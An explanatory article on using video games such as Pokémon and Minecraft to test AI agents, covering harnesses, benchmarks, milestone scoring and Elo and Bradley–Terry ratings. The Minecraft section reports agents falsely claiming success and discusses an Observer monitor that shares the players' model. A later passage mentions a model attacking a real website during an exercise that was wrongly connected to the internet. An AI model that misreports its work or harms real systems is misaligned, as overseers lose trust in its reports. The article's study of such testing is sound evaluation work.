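# Video games as shared tests of AI agents and as a way to explain AI to the public

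## What it means to test an AI agent in a video game

Researchers have tested AI on games for decades. Since early 2025, AI companies have also used well-known video games such as Pokémon and Minecraft to test language models, the systems behind chatbots like Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. An ordinary test marks a model's answers to separate questions, but a game lasts for hours or days and every move changes what comes next. Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI's intelligence* that a long game lets researchers follow a model's reasoning, decisions and progress toward a goal, and that such a game is closer to the jobs people now want AI to do.

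Millions of people already know these games. Someone who can't interpret a table of test scores can still see that a character keeps walking into a wall. This matters to people who work on AI safety, because they want to find out how AI systems behave and let everyone else see it too.

### One button press at a time

In February 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, began streaming the model's attempts at Pokémon Red live on Twitch. Pokémon Red is a 1990s Game Boy game in which the player explores a small world, catches creatures and fights with them. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes a typical moment. Claude was heading for map position (24,24) when a wild Zubat, a bat-like creature, appeared. The model wrote a paragraph noting the Zubat and the plan to flee such fights and save resources. It then pressed one button, checked the state of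 the game and repeated the process.

The game, with its rules and current state, is the *environment*, and a button press is an *action*. An *observation* is the information the model receives about that state, which can be much less than a human player gets. Claude received nothing between observations, so it never saw its character walk or heard it bump into a tree. It also misread the pixel art so often that David Hershey, the Anthropic employee behind the project, added an overlay to the picture and a way to read the game's memory.

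An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task by repeatedly observing, choosing an action, taking it and seeing the result. Michael Andrzejewski, who built a Minecraft safety test at a hackathon, contrasts agents with tools such as image generators, which give one response and wait for the user. An agent can take a long series of steps that nobody specified in advance, which makes it more useful but harder to predict.

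A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs software, called the *harness*, to turn the game into input and the model's output into button presses. The harness usually stores the model's notes as well. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, says that anyone who tests an agent is "evaluating the harness and the model working together". A good result may therefore owe as much to the harness as to the model.

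A *run* is one attempt from a defined start to a defined end, which need not be the end of the game. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (Hu, 2026) capped a run at 2,000 turns, each consisting of one screenshot and one decision. A *benchmark* fixes the task, the rules and the scoring so that people can compare different systems. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 170 tasks in 34 browser games. Every model gets the same instruction template and a fixed step limit, and a program reads the result from the game's variables. Claude's Pokémon stream is less standardized. According to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, a December 2025 post, Hershey kept the harness simple and nearly constant from one Claude model to the next. That makes the Claude models roughly comparable with each other, but not with the GPT and Gemini models, which played with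 more help.

### Finishing the game and behaving well in it

A capability test measures whether the agent can finish the game. A safety test checks whether it keeps to the limits its operators set, reports honestly on what it did, and pursues the goal they intended. One run can serve as both tests.

In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four agents into a newly generated Minecraft world and gave them one objective, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. All four ran on Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose Google model. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes and died 605 times along the way. This shows that the agents can beat the game, at least on the Easy setting and when they play by writing short programs instead of using a screen and keyboard.

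The same run also tested the agents' conduct. The agents had instructions to be honest about their actions and not to exploit flaws in the game or in its evaluation. A fifth agent, the Observer, did not play but checked the players' claims against the record. Some of those claims were false. One agent's program announced a success that had not happened, and the agent retracted the announcement two minutes later. One second after burning to death, another agent reported that it was coming back with twelve units of blaze powder, a rare ingredient. A teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. The Observer flagged no specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal objective without doing what its designers wanted, and the researchers found no safety incidents when they read the logs themselves.

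This is decent evidence, but it has two weaknesses. The Observer ran on the same model as the players, so it could miss the same things they did. What counts as an "exploit" is also a matter of judgement. The agents read the dragon's internal state out of the game, including the number of its current behaviour phase, and all four once jumped into the void to reset a stuck dragon. The objective permitted any means within the rules of survival mode, and human players use the void shortcut too, but a stricter designer might still have objected to some of this.

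Testing an agent's honesty requires a record that the agent does not write. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which covers everything the agent produced and did during an attempt, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Games record the outcome automatically. In one Pokémon run, Claude deleted its notes on a cave called Mt. Moon because it mistakenly believed it had found the way through, when the game state showed it was back at a nearby Pokémon Center. The game state can show that an agent's account is wrong, but it can't by itself distinguish an error like this one from a lie.

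### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The two kinds of test reflect a distinction between *capability* and *propensity*. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) say that a model has the capability to do something if it would usually succeed when it tried. Its propensities are what it tends to do. A model that knows how to instruct someone in making a bioweapon but refuses to do so has the capability without the propensity. They expect propensities to matter more as models improve, because fewer dangerous actions will be beyond their abilities.

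An agent can do badly at a task because it lacks an ability or because of how it tends to behave. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that communicates very well but may do badly at persuasion because it has little tendency to manipulate. The cause is less clear in a case from Pokémon. Claude Opus 4.5 spent about four days and 8,000 reasoning steps circling a gym (a building where the player fights for a badge), looking for an open path when it needed to cut down a tree. A score taken at that point would have recorded only a failure. The model gave up, spent more than 13,000 steps on other parts of the game, then came back and found the right tree almost immediately, so it could evidently recognise the tree. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* attributes the delay to the model's attention, which seemed to screen out anything that didn't match what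 it was looking for.

A model's propensities also change with its instructions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes using system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts, to move a model up or down a scale of some tendency. The Minecraft agents had explicit instructions to be honest and not to exploit flaws, so their good conduct is stronger evidence of how the model behaves under such instructions than of how it would behave without them.

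Many safety tests describe a situation to a model and record how it says it would behave. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that these answers are a poor guide to how agents behave. A questionnaire gives the model a short description with the relevant facts picked out and a few options to choose from. An agent has to find those facts among a lot of other material, can take actions nobody listed, and has to deal with the results. They concede that their case is preliminary and that the question is empirical.

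If this criticism of questionnaires is right, some games have an advantage over them. The criticism also covers MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark made from text adventures, because the model reads a scene and picks a numbered option. On this view, a good test makes the agent act and live with the consequences, and a long run of Pokémon or Minecraft comes much closer to that.

### From Atari to language models

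Atari games gave the field a common testbed. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), by Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and Bowling, offered a single interface to hundreds of Atari 2600 games, so that researchers could try one general method on many different tasks. The best-known result came from DeepMind, now part of Google, whose Deep Q-Network learned 49 of the games from raw pixels, without engineering for any particular game (Moufarek and Bolton, *From Atari to EVE Online*, 2026). It used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) credits Deep Q-Network as the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large fraction of the games.

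The next systems played harder games. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, ten years earlier than many experts had expected, and its successor AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing against itself. StarCraft II, a war game, added real-time play and hidden information, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's Grandmaster rank in 2019. The same year, OpenAI published its work on Dota 2, in which two teams of five compete, so players must also cooperate with their teammates. Each of these systems was specialized for one game and had trained on it.

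Language models changed that. Claude was not built to play Pokémon. It started with some knowledge of the game, such as the names of the gym leaders and the order in which to fight them, and worked out the rest as it played. Early results were poor, but in June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed with a minimal harness that supplied only images. Minecraft agents followed a similar course. Earlier systems had either trained on large amounts of play or paired a language model with planners and other aids specific to the game. The team that beat the dragon in October 2026 was made up of ordinary coding agents with a single paragraph of instructions about the objective. For safety research this is the most important step, because the model in the game is now the same model that people use at work. Researchers might therefore learn something about its habits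 elsewhere by watching it play, which they could not have hoped to do with AlphaStar.

### What a test world needs

Andrzejewski argues that any simulation for testing agents should be replicable, realistic, understandable and editable, and that Minecraft is all four.

An experiment is replicable if somebody else can run it. Andrzejewski put the code online and says it takes five minutes to get started. A model's output varies between attempts, so the same experiment may give a different result each time. A serious test therefore needs several runs, and a single win on a live stream is weak evidence.

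The argument for Minecraft's realism is that it is three-dimensional and has many players, so it reproduces some of the spatial and social sides of life. This is the weakest of the four. Andrzejewski's own agent, whose job was to fill a marked-off area with diamond, typed commands that could each change up to 32,768 blocks, which is not much like moving through space. Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, says in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games". It probably makes more sense to ask whether a game reproduces the particular pressure under study, such as a long task or a tempting shortcut, than whether it is realistic overall.

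A world is understandable if an observer can see what the agent is doing without reading logs, though logs should exist for anyone who needs the detail. Speed can make an agent hard to follow even when its actions are visible. Andrzejewski's agent acted in full view of the human players, but too quickly for them to step in.

A game is editable if researchers can change its world to fit their question, for instance by adding a boundary to see whether the agent respects it. Andrzejewski does not discuss one drawback, which is that the more researchers change a famous game, the less it resembles the one the audience knows.

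Testing agents in games also takes money and time. Hu's 2,000 decisions in Pokémon cost $93.87, and the Minecraft team's win cost about $520 at Google's introductory prices, or $1,040 at the standard ones. Those are small sums for a research project, but they add up over many runs and many models. Time can be the bigger obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 813 hours to finish Pokémon Blue in 2025, and by the end of that year nobody had run all the leading models through a complete game on the same harness. Short browser games avoid much of the problem. They are lightweight and easy to reset, and the *GameWorld* software pauses them while the model is computing, so a model does not lose just because it is slow.

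Agents can also fail in a game without doing damage, provided the game is isolated from real systems. The Minecraft agents burned, drowned and fell 605 times, and the researchers got a log of every death. Andrzejewski notes that most problems with agents are first discovered after deployment, when they harm real users. A simulation that isn't isolated doesn't offer the same protection. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's account of a security exercise that was mistakenly connected to the internet, in which a model attacked a real website as though it were part of the simulation. In Google DeepMind's work on EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of people share one universe, the agents start in an offline copy, away from the live players.

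People who test agents in famous games claim that games reveal how agents behave better than questions and answers can, and that a familiar game lets non-experts see that behaviour for themselves. Andrzejewski chose Minecraft partly for the second reason, after finding that most students in a 2023 computer science class thought human-level AI was at least a century away. A reader of *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* similarly said that benchmark numbers mean little to anyone who doesn't know the tasks, but that they knew Pokémon's tasks from childhood. The models' training data also covers those tasks, because people have written a huge amount about the game online. Another participant in that discussion thought this contaminated the test in one sense but also made the models' failures more striking.

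## How a model is connected to a game, and how much help it gets

Some harnesses leave most of the playing to the model and others leave very little, and viewers of the stream can't easily tell which parts the model did.

### One turn of the loop

Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) ran a competition in which agents played the opening of Pokémon Emerald, a later game in the series than Red. Their paper, *The PokeAgent Challenge*, describes a harness they published for others to build on. Each turn, the harness takes a frame from the emulator, the program that runs the old game on a modern computer, and adds text about the player's creatures, such as their levels and remaining health. It sends all this to the model along with the current objectives and a record of recent turns.

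The model replies with some reasoning and a request to use a *tool*, a function that the harness provides. The harness runs the tool, the game changes, and a new frame starts the next turn. One tool presses buttons. Another takes a destination on the map and finds a route with A*, a standard algorithm for finding short paths, so the model only has to choose where to go. A viewer who sees the character walk around a fence may credit the model for a route that the algorithm found.

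The harness also determines whether the game pauses while the model chooses an action. On the well-known Claude, Gemini and GPT streams, the emulator freezes between actions, so the model has no time limit. In the PokéAgent competition, the game keeps running, so a slow model loses time.

Memory is harder to arrange. A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to send it everything it needs each time. A long game produces far more text than fits in the model's *context window*, the amount it can take in at once. The PokéAgent harness typically starts trimming the history after about 20 turns. It keeps the model's replies and short summaries of its actions, and discards old descriptions of the game. Discoveries that may matter later, such as a location or a strategy that worked, go into a separate store that the harness can search.

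Since these notes replace the history, an error in them can last. Karten and colleagues report that a Claude model could follow the wrong path for a long time after false information got into its context. Losing a correct note is just as bad. A reader commenting on Bradshaw's *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026) recalls that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote down what a floor switch looked like, used the note to solve later puzzles, and then deleted it while tidying its files.

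More information doesn't always help, either. When the PokéAgent organisers let their agent consult Pokémon wikis, it sometimes played worse, because it found contradictory advice or advice for a different version of the game. The organisers left the wikis out of their baselines.

### Four kinds of connection

The simplest connection gives the model screenshots and lets it choose which buttons to press. The model has to recognise what is on the screen, work out where it is, plan a route and carry it out press by press. Until recently, models did very badly at this. The blogger qingze's post *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* cites VideoGameBench, a benchmark that uses raw screenshots and button presses with no pausing. The best models completed 0.48% of its games. Claude Fable 5 has since finished Pokemon FireRed from images alone.

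Even with this little help, a language model starts with some knowledge of the game's controls, because it has read what the A button does. Tom's Hardware's *Developer trains a small AI on a single RTX 3080 Ti* (2026) describes a hobby project whose model had no such knowledge. The developer, stmonty, trained it on 42,382 greyscale frames from Pokémon Red, and it learned what each button does by predicting what comes next. From a save in the room where the player picks a first creature, the model picked one in 52 of 100 attempts, while random presses never did. Stmonty points out that pressing A repeatedly would also have worked, and that the aim was for the model to discover this.

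The second kind of connection adds data read from the game's memory to the screenshots, so the model has less to work out from the images. Most of the famous Pokémon runs used this kind. Rock Tunnel, for example, is a dark cave, and human players usually get a move called Flash to light it up. Claude's harness marks the tiles Claude can walk on even in the dark, so Claude doesn't need Flash. According to another reader of Bradshaw's post, Claude Opus 4.7 went to get Flash anyway.

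Designers can decide how much of the game's memory to reveal. The PokéAgent organisers supply the creatures' health but not the state of puzzles or the position of moving obstacles. One competing team, Deepest, further limited its route-finder to tiles the agent had already seen, which is roughly what a human player has to work with.

In the third kind, the model writes programs using a *bot library*, a collection of ready-made commands for controlling a character. The Gemini 4 team that beat Minecraft played this way. The commands handle individual movements, but the model has to anticipate what might go wrong, because a program can take many actions before the model sees the result.

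Heatz, the winning entry in PokéAgent's speedrunning track, did something similar in Pokémon without a ready-made library. A language model divided the route into subgoals and, for each one, wrote a script to reach it and a test to check whether the agent had succeeded. When a script failed, the model read a summary of the attempt and revised the script or the subgoal. Heatz then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and to improve on them by trial and error. The networks learned to take shorter routes and skip unnecessary fights, neither of which was written into the scripts. Heatz used the language model only before the final run.

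The fourth kind leaves the model the least to do. The harness reads the state of the game and lists the legal options, and the model picks one. In September 2026 at least two developers connected Jev, a new model from TypeSafe AI, to Pokémon Red in this way. Jev receives a list of options with some facts about them and returns a choice with a confidence figure. It is not a language model and doesn't read the screen.

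Andrew Boyd, whose company sells a platform for building AI agents, announced that Jev had finished Pokémon Red on September 23, after less than a week. Jev had a lot of help, according to Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (2026). Claude Opus 5 monitored the game log and changed the options and their wording when Jev got stuck. Useful tips from viewers also went into the options. Boyd's list of changes to the harness had 474 entries, most of which paired a failure with the change made in response. Jev had walked into one closed entrance 53 times and crossed the same ladder 124 times in ten minutes.

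The other developer, Christian Mathiesen, first tried giving Jev less help by letting it choose the buttons directly. By his account, it "never left Pallet Town", where the game begins. He then had it choose from a menu of legal options. His project page, *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, shows every decision with Jev's odds. He acknowledges there that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide", which is accurate, though the line leads into an advertisement for his company's guide software.

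It seems fairest to say that Jev, Opus 5, Boyd and the audience beat the game together. Many of the 474 changes record details specific to Pokémon Red, most of which would be useless in another game. A menu also limits what a safety test can show, because an agent that can only pick from options its designers have approved cannot do anything they would have forbidden.

### The Pokémon record, harness by harness

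The public record starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Its harness supplied screenshots, the character's location, a list of walkable tiles, a route-finder and files for notes. The model took about 35,000 actions to reach the area of the third gym out of eight. An earlier Claude model, without this harness or extended reasoning, had failed to leave the starting location.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to Pokémon Red, in May 2025. Its harness gave it more help, including a small map, data on which tiles the character could enter, and separate helper agents prompted to find routes and solve boulder-pushing puzzles. The original run took 813 hours and a second run took 406, the figure Karten and colleagues quote.

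In August 2025, GPT-5 completed Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Its harness supplied screenshots, the location, the party's statistics and the colours of the tiles. The model also had a notepad, a list of goals and a map that it built itself. The steps are almost certainly turns taken by the model, each of which can move the character a long way, although TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* presents them as steps walked by the character.

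Claude's harness stayed simpler, and Claude fell behind. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, spent four days circling a gym, as the previous section described. It then needed just over 50,000 steps to get through a single office building, more than it had used in the whole game up to that point. The key it needed was on the floor, but the model kept dismissing items on the floor as irrelevant, even though the harness labeled them in text. Another building took 112,000 steps. The model then stalled in Victory Road, the last cave, where the player has to push boulders onto switches. Opus 4.6 reached the same cave in about 30,000 steps and stayed there for months.

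Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026. By then the harness had changed again, and Claude could zoom in on part of the screen, save screenshots and send more button presses in one turn. Bradshaw attributes the success mainly to better vision, because Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming. One reader disagrees about what had gone wrong before, saying that Opus 4.6 noticed the tile looked unusual but dismissed it as decoration, which would be a failure of reasoning more than of vision. If that's right, a zoom tool would not have helped Opus 4.6 much.

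Luck also played a part. In earlier runs, Claude often had a creature that knew Dig, a move that takes the player straight out of a cave. It tended to use Dig when it was stuck, which lost its progress on the puzzles. Opus 4.7 happened to throw away the item that teaches the move to make space.

The developer of the Gemini stream responded to criticism of its elaborate harness by removing parts of it. About two months before Claude's win, Gemini finished Pokémon Blue without the map, the tile data or the helper agents. It could still write Python scripts to find routes, and people may disagree about how much help that is.

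Claude's 35,000 actions, Gemini's 406 hours and GPT-5's 6,470 steps can't be compared directly because they are in different units, and Karten and colleagues found no shared definition of a "step", an "action" or a "turn" across the projects. The hours a model takes depend on how fast its servers respond as well as on how well it plays. The models also received different information and different tools, and not all of them played the same game.

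Comparisons within the Claude series are more reliable, but not completely so. Opus 4.7 saved a great many steps by sending longer sequences of button presses, but one reader of Bradshaw's post suspects that it pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to get equally far. The record does show that Opus 4.7 finished a game that earlier Claude models had not, and that Gemini went from winning with a lot of help to winning with much less, but we can't tell from it which company had the best model at any given time.

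### Five models on one harness

To make harnesses comparable, Karten and colleagues describe each one along five dimensions:

- *State representation* is what the model receives, from bare frames to a full readout of the game's memory.
- *Tools* are what it can call on, such as button presses, a route-finder or the ability to run code.
- *Memory* covers notes, summaries and whatever else survives from earlier turns.
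- *Feedback* is any mechanism that checks the model's decisions and prompts it to change course.
- *Fine-tuning* is extra training on the task. The Claude, Gemini and GPT streams used none.

They think the main difference between their harness and the streams is feedback. In their harness, one helper agent analyses why the main agent is stuck, and another checks whether it has really completed an objective. They describe the streams as plain loops of observing and acting. That isn't quite accurate for Claude's stream, which had a "Critic Claude" that reviewed the main model's actions and tried to keep it from getting stuck, until the developer removed it. These harnesses change so often that even careful descriptions soon go out of date.

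The organisers then ran five frontier models using their own harness, from the start of Pokémon Emerald to the first gym leader. The table lists two of the results alongside times for humans and some competition entries.

| Player | Method | Time to beat the first gym |
|---|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | | 18 min |
| Heatz | Neural networks trained from a language model's scripts | 40 min |
| Hamburg PokéRunners | Reinforcement learning | 1 h 15 min |
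| Average human player | | 1 h 22 min |
| Anthonys | Language model with a route-finder and a separate prompt for each phase | 1 h 29 min |
| Deepest | Gemini 2.5 Flash with a guidebook and a route-finder | 2 h 4 min |
| Gemini 3 Flash | PokéAgent harness | 2 h 24 min (average) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | PokéAgent harness | 6 h 25 min to 20 h 45 min |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached every milestone, but it cost three to four times as much as the Gemini models, and its slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest. GPT-5.2 was between Claude and the Gemini models in both time and cost.

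The choice of model matters, since these models got different results with the same harness. The harness matters too, because Deepest used the older Gemini 2.5 Flash and finished 20 minutes sooner than Gemini 3 Flash's average on the organisers' harness. Its guidebook listed where to go and which creature to choose at the start, so some of the planning was done in advance.

Speed also affects the ranking. The game keeps running while a model thinks, so a fast model that makes more moves can beat a slower one that chooses better moves. Gemini 3 Flash was faster than Gemini 3 Pro but needed more actions. Deepest ranked fifth among the entries by time but used the fewest actions, 649 compared with 1,608 for Heatz.

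Without a harness, the frontier models completed effectively 0% of the route. They wandered, repeated actions that had already failed or got stuck in conversations. The organisers also tried three coding harnesses, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and gave them tools for playing the game. These lost track of their progress, although the same underlying models succeeded on the PokéAgent harness. Karten and colleagues concluded in March 2026 that a harness was necessary for any progress. Fable 5's FireRed run three months later suggests that much of the elaborate support compensated for weaknesses in the models of the time.

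The same project measured how much a harness helps in battles between two players' teams. It scored each model by its expected chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Gemma3-1B, a very small open model, scored 29% without a harness and 53% with one. Gemini 3 Flash, a frontier model, scored 71% without one, so the harness closed more than half of the gap between the two models.

### Testing the model or testing the pair

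People who favour a thin harness argue that if software finds the routes and marks the doors, finishing the game doesn't show whether the model could have done either itself. For this reason, many followers of the Claude stream regarded it as the best test of the underlying model.

But a test with a thin harness mostly measures the hardest task left to the model. In Pokémon that was reading blurry pixel art, which Bradshaw's post treats as largely separate from general reasoning. If the harness is too thin, every model scores about zero and the scores can't be used to compare them.

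The opposite position is that a model and its harness should be tested together, because nobody deploys an agent without a harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test of this kind, in which Claude Opus 5 played a set of puzzle games in the same harness that developers put into their products. Karten and colleagues likewise treat a benchmark result as a measure of what the model and harness can do together.

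The second position is stronger for safety questions about what a system can do. Jev could not leave the first town with one harness but finished the game with another. Testing only the first version would have badly underestimated what people could get out of the model a few days later. A failure with a thin harness is therefore weak evidence that a model is incapable of something dangerous, because users will keep improving the software around it.

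Testing only the pair can mislead in the other direction when the question is how a model tends to behave. PokéAgent has a checking agent because its main agent sometimes wrongly concludes that it has finished a task. The system with the checker looks more reliable than the main agent is, and anyone who deploys the main agent without the checker loses that added reliability.

The best approach is probably to test the model and harness that people will use together, then try several models on each harness and several harnesses with each model. Readers of Bradshaw's post asked whether older Claude models would also have won with the new tools. The answer was that nobody knows for certain, because a full game is too long and expensive to repeat. Even a shared harness may suit some models better than others. The option to send many button presses at once helped Opus 4.7, but a weaker model might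 only have made more mistakes with it. PokéAgent makes such comparisons affordable by stopping at the first gym, but this leaves out the later puzzles where Claude spent most of its time.

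## How play becomes a score that others can compare

Gemini 3 Pro once finished a Pokémon game in 173 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 got as far as Victory Road. Karten and colleagues ask which result was better, but there is no good answer because the first is reported as a completion time and the second as a location in the game.

To make scores comparable, the organisers of a shared benchmark fix the version of the game, the starting point, what the model sees, which actions it can take, when a run ends, how to count points and how many runs each model gets. They should also publish their prompts and logs so that others can check or repeat the result.

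### Small rules that change the result

In *VideoGameBench*, Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) tested five models on ten games from the 1990s, three of which they keep secret. The models received the raw frames, a description of the controls and some advice on how to play. The published prompts contain mistakes. The one for Pokémon Crystal describes the opening of Pokémon Red, in which the player starts in Pallet Town and chooses between Bulbasaur, Charmander and Squirtle. Crystal starts in another town with other creatures. The prompt for the PC games describes a grid drawn over the screen, but the models never received this grid. These mistakes probably made little difference, since the models hardly got anywhere, but nobody outside the project could have found the Pokémon mistake if the prompts had been private.

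A model's score also depends on the rule for ending a run. VideoGameBench's rules allow 20 times the length of a human walkthrough, or more than 226 hours for Pokémon Crystal. To save money, Zhang and colleagues stopped their runs much earlier. A run ended if the screen stayed the same for more than 100 steps, for example, or if the model used $30 (about 2,000 steps) without reaching a new checkpoint. Claude Opus 4.5 circled a Pokémon gym for 8,000 steps before getting in, so it would have failed under the $30 limit. A limit in dollars also gives a cheap model more moves than an expensive one.

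Time limits can have a similar effect. Besides the race to the first gym, PokéAgent has a competition in which agents battle each other. Language models in these battles sometimes ran out of time and lost, or switched to a simpler method when time was short. The organisers have since added a separate leaderboard with almost unlimited time to measure how well slow models choose their moves.

The weakest part of a score is often the number of runs behind it, because runs are expensive. VideoGameBench gave each model one run per game. It repeated three of the games with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found little variation, but this isn't very reassuring, since a model that can't reach the first checkpoint will score zero every time. GameWorld, a benchmark of browser games, reran all its tests several times and reports that the overall scores changed only a little.

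### Scoring against a human

Many Atari games keep their own score, but a point in one game is worth nothing in another. Researchers therefore convert each result to a *human-normalised score*:

100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human's score − random score)

Random play gets 0% and the human reference player gets 100%. An agent that does worse than random gets a negative number.

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, the 2015 paper on DeepMind's Deep Q-Network, reported the agent's gain over random play as a percentage of a human player's gain. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, random play scored 1.7 points, the human 31.8 and the agent 401.2. The agent therefore beat random play by 399.5 points and the human beat it by 30.1, so the agent's normalized score was about 1,327%. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to explore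 a series of rooms and find keys, the agent got 0%.

The average of these two results is about 664%. Someone who saw only that figure would think the agent was more than six times as good as a person, even though it made no progress in one of the two games. A single large score can outweigh many failures. An agent with 1,327% in one game and 0% in nine others would average 133%, which looks better than human.

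The median is less sensitive than the mean to a single huge score, but it can hide failures. Across the 49 games used to test Deep Q-Network, an agent could score zero in 24 and still have a median above 100% if it beat the human in the other 25. The safest approach is to publish the score for every game, as the 2015 paper did, and to treat any single number as a rough summary.

The percentage also depends on the human reference player's score. If that player had scored 62 points in Breakout instead of 31.8, the same agent would have got about 663%. "Superhuman" here means better than the person or people who set the reference score, which may be far below an expert's.

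### Counting milestones

Pokémon has no running score, and grading agents only on whether they finish the game would give nearly all early agents a zero. Benchmarks for long games therefore divide the route into milestones and give partial credit.

PokéAgent's route has 15 milestones, ending with a win over Roxanne, the first gym leader. An agent's rank depends first on how many milestones it reaches. Among those that reach all 15, time decides the order, and the number of actions breaks any ties. Of the 22 teams with valid entries, six completed the route. Each milestone counts the same regardless of difficulty, so an agent that gets stuck just before Roxanne scores 14 out of 15, or 93%, even if the fight would have been the hardest part.

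Scoring also requires detecting when an agent reaches a milestone. On the Gemini stream, viewers marked progress by hand. VideoGameBench uses YouTube walkthroughs in which the uploader has labelled the start or end of each level. Its software takes the video frame at each of these points and reduces it to a *perceptual hash*, a short code that is similar for pictures that look alike. It does the same with every frame of the model's game and counts a checkpoint as reached when the two codes are close enough.

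Matching the screen in a model's run to images from a walkthrough makes it easy to add new games, but the matching can fail. In Kirby's Dream Land, a platform game, the player's health bar may look different in the walkthrough and in the model's run. In The Incredible Machine, a puzzle game, the only sign of a finished level is a tiny textbook on the screen, which barely changes the code for the whole picture. GameWorld avoids this problem by reading the game's variables. For each task, it records whether the agent succeeded and how far it progressed toward the target, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ouyang and colleagues found that agents were far from finishing tasks reliably but often made real progress, which a success rate alone would have hidden.

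Milestone scores look more precise than they are. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.48% on VideoGameBench, from the previous section, is an average over ten games. The full table shows that Gemini reached the first checkpoint in Kirby's Dream Land, worth 4.8% of that game, and scored zero in the other nine.

GPT-4o came second with 0.09%. It also reached one checkpoint, but in Pokémon Crystal, where the first checkpoint is worth only 0.9%. Gemini's score is five times as high because it made progress in a different game, so the scores are not evidence that it played better. The paper is also inconsistent about what a checkpoint is worth. One passage gives every checkpoint in a game equal weight, and another weights each one by when it appears in the walkthrough.

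VideoGameBench Lite, a smaller version with three games, pauses while the model thinks. Gemini scored 1.6% on it, more than three times its score on the full benchmark, but only because the 4.8% it earned for reaching the same Kirby checkpoint was divided by three games instead of ten. The pause did help GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached that checkpoint only when the game paused and so also scored 1.6%.

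A benchmark can't distinguish between models when almost all of them score zero, so Zhang and colleagues built three much easier games. Gemini and Claude both clicked on ten out of ten circles, but when they had to drag a circle along a path, Claude succeeded only once in ten tries and Gemini never did. Claude solved eight of ten simple mazes, and Gemini solved five. One of the researchers completed all three games through the same interface, so the interface didn't cause the models' failures. These small tests are probably more informative about the models of early 2025 than the 0.48% score is.

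### Ratings from matches

In a competitive game, agents can play each other, so nobody has to decide what a milestone is worth. But ranking the agents by their wins and losses is difficult when some have faced stronger opponents than others.

The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each agent a positive number for its strength. If agent A has strength *a* and agent B has strength *b*, then:

probability that A beats B = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

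An agent with strength 3 should beat an agent with strength 1 in three matches out of four. A program calculates the strengths that make the full set of match results most likely. Two agents that have never played each other can still be compared through opponents they have both played.

Elo, the system familiar from chess, is based on essentially the same formula but updates the ratings after each match:

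new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how far one match can move the rating. An unexpected win raises the rating more than an expected one.

The order of matches affects an Elo rating. Suppose an agent loses ten matches to an opponent with a fixed rating and then wins ten. Its rating falls during the losses, so each later win is less expected and earns more points, and the agent finishes above where it started. If it wins the first ten and loses the next ten, it finishes below. Bradley–Terry gives the agent the same rating in either case.

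The agents in PokéAgent's battles stay the same throughout an evaluation, so an old match is as informative as a new one. Karten and colleagues therefore use Bradley–Terry, which weights all matches equally, as their main rating. They consider the Elo on Pokémon Showdown, the battle simulator they use, too noisy. Elo gives recent matches more weight, which makes sense for human players because they improve or get out of practice. To see how uncertain a rating is, Karten and colleagues refit it many times on random resamples of the matches.

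The organisers also compared four rating methods on more than 1.6 million matches. The methods agreed on the top three agents, each of which had played at least 250 times. They disagreed from fourth place down, and Elo sometimes differed from Bradley–Terry by more than the margins of error. For a leaderboard that updates live, the organisers recommend Glicko-1, a relative of Elo that also estimates how uncertain each rating is and gave results close to Bradley–Terry's.

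This kind of rating only has meaning within the group that played. Gemini 3 Flash's 71% chance of beating a random opponent, cited in the previous section, came from matches against other AI agents. Kakuna, a system the organisers trained specially for these battles, also has a rating of 71% under one set of rules, but its opponents were human players, so the two figures can't be compared.

Bradley–Terry also assumes that one number is enough to describe an agent, so it can't represent a rock-paper-scissors pattern, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. An agent's strength can also change with the rules. FoulPlay, a program that searches through possible moves, came first under the current Pokémon rules and eighth under the rules of the original games.

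### Running a public league

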